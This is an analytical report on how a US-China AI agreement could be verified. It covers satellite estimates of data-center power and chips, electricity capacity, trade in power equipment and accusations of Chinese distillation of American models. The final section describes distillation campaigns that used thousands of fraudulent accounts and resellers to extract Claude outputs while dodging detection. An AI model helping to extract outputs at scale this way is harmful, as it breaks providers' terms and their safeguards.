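The search usually starts with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned Google Earth images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana. Sometimes a search for one site turns up others, as when the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

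A data center looks much like a warehouse or factory from above, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units (rectangular boxes with fans on top), a row of identical backup generators, and a substation. American substations are open grey yards full of cables, while Chinese ones are often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

Free satellite images are detailed enough to monitor a site but not to measure it. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same ground often, but each pixel is ten metres across, so an analyst sees little more than cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes pixels of about 30 centimetres. A recent image at high resolution costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A government could easily afford this, but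 the price limits how often a research group can check a site.

### From fans to megawatts to chips

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity rises predictably with the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. From there it calculates:

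IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat that comes from power supplies and lighting instead of computers.

The analyst must identify the type of cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so the formula gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Even with the right type, the actual capacity can be anywhere from half to double the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

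Errors in practice have been smaller. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity at two sites, and its estimates there were almost exact. Where it could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These checks probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data.

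Permits give a second estimate of a data center's power. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough to power the whole site, though this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates from different kinds of evidence, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW) of total power per building, and settled on 147 MW.

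The last step converts power into chips. If the owner has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI uses that. Otherwise it calculates:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip. For most chips not made by Nvidia, they bring the total to 1.74 times the chip's own power. The power per chip depends on the chip model, which satellite images don't show. Epoch AI infers the model from its estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of the TPU v6e and v7, two generations of Google's own AI processor.

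### Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses images to trace the construction of a Google data center in Nebraska. Land clearing began in November 2021, and three buildings went into operation in April 2024, in November 2024 and, by estimate, at the end of June 2026. Each building has 79 MW of IT power, for a total of 237 MW. Epoch AI puts the site's computing capacity at 3.93 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ a second, so the site is equivalent to about 199,000 H100s, each using about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) of IT power.

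The number of chips in the formula is proportional to the power, so an error in the cooling estimate carries straight through.

| Assumption | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 237 MW | 199,000 |
| Cooling estimate halved | 119 MW | 100,000 |
| Cooling estimate doubled | 474 MW | 398,000 |
| Cooling estimate too high by a factor of 1.4 | 169 MW | 142,000 |
| Cooling estimate too low by a factor of 1.4 | 332 MW | 279,000 |
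| Cooling estimate right, first building's chips throughout | 237 MW | 120,000 |
| Cooling estimate right, third building's chips throughout | 237 MW | 333,000 |

The last two rows show that the type of chip matters almost as much as the worst cooling error. Epoch AI estimates that the first building has 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, each with 79 MW of power. The estimates differ because Google's newer processors do far more computing per watt.

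Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one of the Omaha buildings, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which by the industry's usual conversion is about 212 MW. The estimate from the image was within 1% of that figure. However, the permit does not show how much cooling the computers need, and the towers' capacity is more than twice the 79 MW of IT power that Epoch AI assigns to each building. Spare towers could account for the gap, since the building must stay cool when a tower breaks down, but Epoch AI does not explain it in its summary of the site.

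Better records of who owns which chips would improve estimates of chip numbers more than another satellite image would. Mistakes in reading cooling units should partly cancel out across many sites, but mistakes about which chips a company owns will not, because Epoch AI applies the same ownership data to all of that company's buildings.

### The sites that are missing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the directory in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that these sites held an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the directory's share had reached 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%, so it may still leave out 21% to 70% of the world's capacity.

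Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Its method can also miss sites under 100 MW, which attract less news coverage, and it acknowledges that together these sites could hold a significant amount of computing power. At Omaha's average of 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, a 100 MW site would hold about 84,000 H100-equivalents. With the newest chips at Omaha it would hold about 140,000, so sites of this size matter more with each generation of chips. All the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would fit into eight sites just under 100 MW.

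Some large data centers are also hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### Neighbours, utilities and press releases

In the United States, a foreign observer can draw on many sources that publish information for other reasons. The Federation of American Scientists study follows xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2024 the local utility published a Google Earth image marking an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. The study infers from the size of a third substation that it would also supply about 150 MW. That fits the utility's announcement in May 2025 that xAI had asked for another 150 MW.

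According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July it obtained approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. A treaty monitor would do much the same on a larger scale, comparing a declared limit with a count from above, objecting, and counting again. The check worked here because the limit was public and people living nearby were free to complain.

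Company announcements are less reliable. In October 2024 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said that a 100 MW data center in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, although an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. According to the study, the steel was still only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "complete". Khazna also moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026 in the April announcement.

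A Chinese analyst could check much of an American promise about data center capacity remotely, using permits, utility notices and local newspapers. Because this information is already public, the United States could not trade it for Chinese concessions. However, local governments differ in what they publish, and contracts between AI developers and the cloud companies that house their chips are often secret.

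### China from above

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling units on their roofs, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

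Images also suggest which buildings are running. One shows water vapour over a cooling tower. Another shows coloured "ghosts" on some fans, which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists three buildings, with 170 MW, as operating. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December 2026, partly because a local government announced in September that the building's completion paperwork was done.

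Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared the power estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are reasonably close, which supports the estimate.

The number of chips is much less certain. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei fills the buildings with its own Ascend processors about four months after making a sale. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in Memphis. Images can therefore show that the largest American sites are far ahead, but they could not show whether Huawei was keeping to a limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents.

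Estimates for two more Chinese sites depend heavily on the assumed chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia whose chips may belong to ByteDance, and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a campus in Hebei province.

| Site | IT power | Assumed chips | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | Google TPUs, v5e to v7 | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
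| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | Huawei 910C | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Huawei 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 5.3 kW |

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity because it assumes that Zhangbei, Alibaba's site, holds the much slower H20s. If Alibaba had installed Huawei's 910C in the same racks instead, the site would have about 94,000 H100-equivalents at the Ulanqab rate, and its roof could look exactly the same in satellite images.

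The public directory covers few Chinese sites. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a map that reuses Epoch AI's data, showed three in September 2026, out of 86 worldwide, which Globaïa attributes to the limits of open sources. Since then, Epoch AI has published work on at least four Chinese sites, including Huawei's Wuhu campus. The three Chinese sites in the table hold 236,000 H100-equivalents, or about 13% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated were in China around the end of 2025. Adding Wuhu, which Cottier and Bye think probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger, would raise the share to roughly a sixth. The true share is probably lower because China has added chips since that estimate.

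Commercial trackers claim to see much more. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a database that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to clients. The database lists more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, with over 24 GW of capacity. Outsiders cannot easily check the capacity figure, and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

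Everlyn and colleagues say the record is thin partly because of the companies involved. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, rents nearly all of it, and files no annual report with American regulators. Most of the original documents are in Chinese. *Design Studio*, a student project that mapped data centers around Zhangjiakou, found that some Chinese websites and databases were closed to users abroad and that global map services sometimes blurred the area around the buildings.

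China also publishes a good deal. Local governments announce approvals and completions, companies advertise their capacity, and journalists visited data centers in Guizhou province in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*. But the authorities tightly control dissent, so a complaint like the one in Memphis is unlikely in China. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, reports that large projects now need central government approval before construction starts. Beijing should therefore have a list of these projects that it could hand over if an agreement required declarations.

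Fast construction also makes monitoring difficult. Everlyn and colleagues say that China routinely finishes 100 MW data centers in under 12 months. Al Jazeera's open-source investigators used satellite images to follow a campus in Ulanqab from farmland in July 2025 to a first phase of nearly 200 MW, which the developer handed to customers in late October 2026, according to Lebanon24 (2026). Globaïa estimates what happened between observations by drawing a straight line from one to the next. A treaty monitor would need pictures every month or two, which is easy for a government with its own satellites.

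### A hundred thousand chips on paper

Chinese tenders and approvals can also mislead. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on plans for 39 data centers, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would use more than 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The United States did not allow exports of either chip to China at the time. Bloomberg relied on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. About 70% of the chips, or some 80,500, were to go into one complex near the town of Yiwu, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Another project, by the energy company Nyocor, would start with 250 servers holding about 2,000 chips and lease them to the start-up Infinigence AI, according to The Decoder.

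Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site outside Yiwu, but the site is not evidence that the companies had 80,500 restricted chips. The documents did not explain how the companies would get them, and American officials doubted that they could. Asia Business Daily ran the headline *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, although its article questions whether China could obtain the chips.

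Newer satellite images could now test the plan. At Omaha's rate, 80,500 H100-equivalents need about 100 MW, and a complex of that size should have rows of cooling units outside. If there are none, the plan has failed or shrunk. But images could not show whether any chips inside are H100s or Huawei chips.

### Who is using the chips

Epoch AI labels its guesses about owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. It rates both Google DeepMind's use of Omaha and ByteDance's connection to the VNET campus in Ulanqab as speculative. Knowing the tenant would not reveal whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. Epoch AI puts the average power use of such sites at 60% to 80% of capacity. Satellites that record heat may improve on this estimate. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has pixels of 3.5 metres, and useful signs of activity should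 be visible at that level of detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. These signs would show how heavily a building was being used, but not what its chips were computing.

The size of a site is also a poor guide to the size of the models its owner can train. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. Without a network, the largest possible training run is smaller than the site's total capacity suggests. Fast links between several sites may allow a larger run than any one site could support.

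Training is hard to spread across distant sites because the chips must keep combining their results. Chips in one building can do this almost instantly. Between sites 2,000 km apart, a signal in optical fibre takes 10 milliseconds each way, and the links carry far less data than the cables inside a building. Developers can let each site work alone for longer before combining results, but the copies of the model then diverge and some of the computation is wasted.

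Training one model across several data centers works at least to some extent, since Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model on chips in more than one data center. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a much bolder claim, that a Chinese research network linking 40 cities over 2,000 km reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. The network opened in December 2025, and Introl, a data center company, did not test the claim. Efficiency also depends on the task, and a job whose parts rarely need to communicate would do well on almost any network. The figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone in China has trained a large model this way.

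If spreading the work across many data centers becomes routine, limiting the size of any single one will achieve little. A limit on a country's total number of chips would still make sense, but the monitor would have to find the small sites as well as the large ones.

### Sites that nobody declares

Epoch AI's researchers almost always have a lead before they look at an image. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, it is doubtful that analysts could find even very large data centers without one, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Cottier and Bye did search broadly across China's main data center hubs, but the government has designated only eight such regions, and someone hiding a data center would build it elsewhere.

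Someone hiding a data center could use an existing factory, which already has a substation and a reason to give off heat, or keep each site well under 100 MW. He could also put the cooling equipment indoors, though this would make it less efficient. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed a comparatively unlikely hiding place because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They think underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier.

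A country hiding a data center is easiest to catch during construction. Before the roof goes on, images can show the building's foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists study suggests that an analyst might use them to estimate the number of server racks. After that, the outside changes little. A monitor with an archive of images could look back at the construction of any suspicious building, provided someone had photographed the site at the right time.

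## Electricity: generating capacity as an item of exchange

Every data center, declared or hidden, needs a steady supply of electricity, and China is far ahead of the United States in generating it. Both governments publish how much their power stations can generate, and satellites can photograph all the large ones. Generating capacity is therefore the easiest item in a bargain to count, but finding out how much of the electricity goes to AI is much harder.

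### The official figures

Installed capacity is the most that a country's power stations could produce at one moment. China's National Energy Administration put the country's capacity at 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The Energy Information Administration, the American government's energy statistics office, counted 1,297 GW in the United States at the end of April in its *Monthly Energy Review* (2026).

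The gap in newly added capacity is even wider. China added 550 GW in 2025, four-fifths of it wind and solar, according to figures from the China Electricity Council, an association of power companies, reported in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026). The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (EIA, 2026).

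| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 1,297 GW (April 2026) | 4,160 GW (October 2026) |
| Added in 2025 | 53 GW | 550 GW |
| Expected additions in 2026 | 86 GW | More than 350 GW |
| Who publishes the figures | EIA | NEA and the China Electricity Council |

The two totals cover slightly different things. The American one includes 48 GW of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. Batteries made up 15 GW of the American additions in 2025 and 24 GW of those planned for 2026. The American total also leaves out small solar installations, such as those on household roofs, and counts each station's summer capacity, which is lower for gas turbines because of the heat.

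### Checking the count from outside

Every month EIA surveys the owners of power stations of 1 MW or more and publishes a spreadsheet of the individual generating units. An analyst in Beijing can download it and look for any listed station on a satellite image. EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026) warns that the monthly figures are estimates, which EIA will correct later "without specific acknowledgment or explanation". A treaty monitor would therefore have to save the spreadsheet each month and compare the versions to find the corrections.

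China publishes totals for each type of power station but no comparable monthly list of units. Global Energy Monitor, an American research organisation, fills much of the gap by compiling lists of individual stations worldwide from permits, company reports, news and satellite images. Its coal list covers units of 30 MW and above. In 2018 its predecessor, CoalSwarm, used satellite photographs to show that developers had resumed building many Chinese coal stations that the central government had told them to suspend.

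Coal and nuclear stations suit this method because they take years to build and have tall, familiar structures. Large solar farms suit it too because they cover several square kilometres. Rooftop panels are too small and numerous to track individually, so outsiders depend on Chinese statistics for those.

Those statistics have some gaps. The monthly output figures cover only "industrial enterprises above the designated size" (National Bureau of Statistics, *Energy Production in November 2025*, 2025), so they leave out households and small firms. Figures on how many hours stations run leave out stations smaller than 6 MW.

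Renewable sources in China generated 3,130 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in the first nine months of 2026, or 41.8% of all generation, according to Xinhua, so total generation was about 7,490 TWh. But China used 8,070 TWh in the same months, according to Yicai's *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (2026). It imports very little electricity, so the missing 580 TWh probably came mostly from producers too small for the output count. Generating that much in nine months takes an average of nearly 90 GW. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers could together draw less than a quarter of that power.

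Forecasts are even less precise. In February the China Electricity Council expected China to add more than 400 GW in 2026 and reach a total of about 4,300 GW by the end of the year (Liao, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*, 2026). By October it had lowered the forecast for additions to more than 350 GW but left the total unchanged (National Business Daily, *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦*, 2026). China ended 2025 with 3,890 GW (gmt8press, *National Energy Administration*, 2026), so adding 350 GW would bring it to 4,240 GW. That is 60 GW below the forecast total, a gap larger than all the capacity the United States built in 2025. The gap is no sign of concealment, since both forecasts are approximate, but a treaty limit in gigawatts would need more precise figures.

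### One campus against a year's building

An AI campus that draws 1 GW, including cooling, would need power equal to 1.9% of the generating capacity that the United States added in 2025 and 0.18% of what China added. That year, American developers added a gigawatt every week on average, and Chinese developers added one every 16 hours.

This comparison makes China look better placed than it is, because a campus runs day and night and a solar farm does not. In February the China Electricity Council expected 400 GW of new capacity, but it counted only about 100 GW of that as effective generating capacity, roughly the amount by which it expected peak demand to rise. A 1 GW campus would take 1% of the effective capacity, and the rest of the economy already needs the remainder. The constraint is much tighter in the United States, where developers plan 43 GW of solar for 2026 but only 6.3 GW of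 gas, the one large source on the list that an operator can run at any time. The campus would need about a sixth of the new gas capacity unless it relied on a mix of sun, wind and batteries.

The campus would barely show up in national statistics. Running at full power, it would use 8.8 TWh a year, or 0.08% of the 10,368 TWh that China consumed in 2025 according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The NEA rounds its capacity total to the nearest 10 GW, so the rounding could hide ten such campuses, each with its own new power station.

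### A ceiling on national capacity

The two governments could agree to limit total generating capacity, and each could check most of the other's promise without the other's permission. Official totals, lists of generating units and satellite images would expose a large breach, such as a hundred extra coal stations.

But the ceiling would do little to restrain AI. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's directory could together draw 19.6 GW, less than 0.5% of China's generating capacity and 1.5% of America's. A government that wanted more AI under a ceiling would take the electricity from other users. Chinese industry used 5,637 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, according to ET Net's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). Saving 1% of that would have freed enough electricity to run seven 1 GW campuses over the same period. A ceiling low enough to constrain data centers would first hurt factories,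 hospitals and households, and governments are unlikely to accept that for the sake of a promise about AI.

Installed capacity is also a poor measure of available electricity. China's power stations ran for an average of 2,406 hours from January to October 2026, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). Part of the fall comes from the growing share of solar farms, which produce nothing at night. But coal stations can run for more hours when demand requires it, so China could supply more electricity to data centers without adding capacity.

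### A ceiling on power for AI

A limit on the electricity that AI sites may use would be closer to the purpose, but much harder to check. A wind farm in Inner Mongolia and a coal station in Shanxi feed the same network, and nobody can tell which of them is supplying a given customer. A contract between a data center and a wind farm determines who pays whom but does not affect where the current flows. Beijing could promise that a new power station would serve only homes, keep that promise, and use the electricity this freed elsewhere to run data centers.

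A monitor could instead look at customers' electricity use. Most buildings use less electricity at night, whereas a large data center draws a high and nearly constant load around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten examine whether utility records of such loads could expose hidden AI sites. They find that a constant 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, stands out in a utility's records but is not unique to data centers. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals have similar loads. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the EIA has identified 137 in the United States, with individual sites of up to 500 MW. A 1 MW data center has a load similar to that of a large supermarket or cold store.

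Such a search also needs the utility's help, and China's big grid companies are state-owned. Koopmanschap and Barten see power records mainly as a complement to satellite images, because a building that looks like a warehouse may use far more electricity than a warehouse would.

China's NEA publishes a statistic close to what a monitor would want, the electricity used by "internet data services". This came to 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8% from a year earlier. That is an average of 12 GW, about half of the 24 GW of Chinese data center capacity in SemiAnalysis's commercial database. But the category covers ordinary web hosting as well as AI, and it may not include companies that run their own servers.

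The official forecasts show how much such definitions matter. The NEA expects China's computing facilities to use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6% of national demand, after growing by at least 100 TWh a year, according to Xinhua. If growth were exactly 100 TWh a year, computing would have used 300 TWh in 2025. The internet data services category used only about 76 TWh that year, judging by its growth rate since. Either the forecast counts facilities that the monthly figure omits, or the NEA expects growth of nearly 145 TWh a year. If the forecast does count more facilities, China could already exceed a treaty limit of 200 TWh under that broader definition while using less than half of it under the narrower one.

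Some new Chinese sites may be easier to monitor because they do not rely only on the grid. By the end of September, provincial authorities had approved 12 projects that connect computing facilities to wind or solar farms by a dedicated line. A meter on such a line measures one customer's supply, but it misses any power the site also draws from the grid.

Full data on the grid would be most useful for finding data centers that a country had failed to declare. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests comparing a country's declared data centers with information about its electrical infrastructure and asking about any large unexplained load. The paper adds that power use reveals very little about what the computers are doing, even when the readings come from equipment inside the building. Meters inside the building are better grouped with proposals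 for monitoring computation itself.

The transparency-security tradeoff is severe here, since a detailed map of the grid would also show an enemy what to bomb or hack. Harack and colleagues propose that the inspected country enter its map into a secure computer system and the monitoring country enter its own estimates from satellites and spies. The system would report only whether the two agreed. They warn that the monitoring country could choose its entries so that the answers revealed the location of important installations, and that the inspected country might work out from the comparison how much its rival already knew. They think the technique has significant potential but needs further study.

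### Turbines in Memphis

A data center can also generate its own electricity, which makes grid records useless. Koopmanschap and Barten call this a relatively simple way to hide at any scale, and they expect it to look normal because American policies encourage data centers to bring their own power.

The dispute over xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis shows how observers can check on-site generation. In April 2025, a photograph from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines there, and xAI held no air permit for any of them. The Federation of American Scientists study describes 15 as permitted, but xAI had only applied for a permit for those 15. The photograph could not show whether the other 20 were running. The mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were on and that xAI was storing the rest. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm opposed to the turbines, then released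 thermal images in which 33 appeared to be giving off heat.

The permit application showed what xAI had asked to run, the photograph showed what it had installed, and the thermal images showed what it was using. The argument over the number of turbines largely ended in July, when the county health department granted the permit for 15, against the wishes of local campaigners. xAI also put turbines at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second data center nearby. Southaven is just across the state line and has a different regulator.

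Unlike a foreign monitor in China, the observers in Memphis could fly over the site and compare the images with a public permit application. Satellites with thermal cameras can do some of this monitoring without permission, but they need a sharper image to tell one hot turbine from its neighbour than to tell whether a whole building is warm. A monitor could also look for the gas supply, since turbines on this scale need a pipeline or constant tanker deliveries.

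### Transformers, turbines and fuel

Deliveries are the easiest kind of promise to check. If China agreed to send the United States a certain number of transformers (machines that change voltage between power lines and users), American buyers would know whether they had arrived. Customs records would also provide an independent count from each country. Both countries classify goods under the same international system, in which gas turbines are under heading 8411, transformers under 8504 and natural gas under 2711. Records from two countries often disagree, as with the servers that China and Malaysia recorded so differently, but large power equipment is difficult to smuggle because of its weight, which can be several hundred tonnes for a major substation's transformer.

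The trade deal of January 2020 is a precedent for fuel. China promised to buy $52.4 billion more American energy over two years than it would have at the 2017 level. Both governments publish monthly trade figures, so researchers outside government could follow the purchases as they happened and see that China fell far short. The monitoring worked well, but the deal failed, partly because the pandemic upset demand and the promised increase was very ambitious.

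Customs officers cannot see where equipment goes after it leaves the port. An exporter cannot tell from trade records whether a turbine went to a hospital or a data center, and operators can move smaller turbines on trailers. Counting deliveries is enough if the recipient may use the equipment as it likes, but not if the seller wants to keep it from supporting AI. Electricity is interchangeable, so a turbine that powers a hospital can free up grid power for a data center.

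The two governments have already bargained over power equipment, though mostly alongside other goods. During the rare-earth dispute of 2025, Washington suspended some licences to supply parts to Chinese nuclear power stations. After meeting Xi that October, Trump said that China would start buying American energy and might buy oil and gas from Alaska. No prominent figure in either government advocates trading power equipment directly for chips, though such a trade would make commercial sense. Chinese manufacturers marketed generating and storage equipment for foreign data centers that are short of power at the Canton Fair in October 2026, according to Yicai. American developers want record numbers of batteries, most of which China makes.

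Americans who want to keep the lead in AI could object that the exchange would give China the chips it lacks and could easily power. At about 1 kW each, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would need 600 MW, as much generating capacity as China added every ten hours in 2025. In return, the United States would get help with a power shortage that it could also reduce by building more gas turbines and transformers at home or buying them from allies, though that would take years.

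American officials also worry about sabotage. In 2020 Trump signed an order to keep equipment from hostile countries out of the main power grid, and in 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid. This worry closely resembles Beijing's complaint about backdoors in the H20 chip, since in both cases the buyer can count the items delivered without knowing everything they do.

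In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps its promise because it would otherwise lose a continuing reward. Magnets work well as a reward because factories keep needing more, but a transformer lasts for decades, and Beijing could not take it back if Washington stopped supplying chips. The two governments could reduce this risk by delivering transformers and chips in instalments, with each shipment depending on the last.

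## Training data: copied model outputs and the custody of TikTok's data

Data is much harder to track than chips or power equipment because it is easy to copy. Two recent disputes between Washington and Beijing concern data. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American models, and Washington pressed TikTok's Chinese owner to give up custody of American users' data.

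### Sixteen million exchanges

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and distillation is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic has a similar rule and does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking these rules. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

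| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

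The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, could look harmless, but variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the copying. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

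Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about DeepSeek on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. The White House repeated the accusation in an April memo.

On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said distillation was the core of these companies'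 strategy.

The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but some of the dates do not fit. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January. DeepSeek later released updated versions of V3, so the agencies may have given the wrong period. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies published no logs that would let a reader correct these errors, though the errors do not disprove the charge.

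### Beijing's reply

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 9 September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the American charge was baseless, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide, and said that American companies' own reports show them extensively distilling Chinese models. The ministry also objected to the regional restrictions in American companies' terms and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

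The charge of double standards has some basis. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But the ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts or the resellers, which are the most specific parts of the accusation.

Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting if the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai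 Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen.

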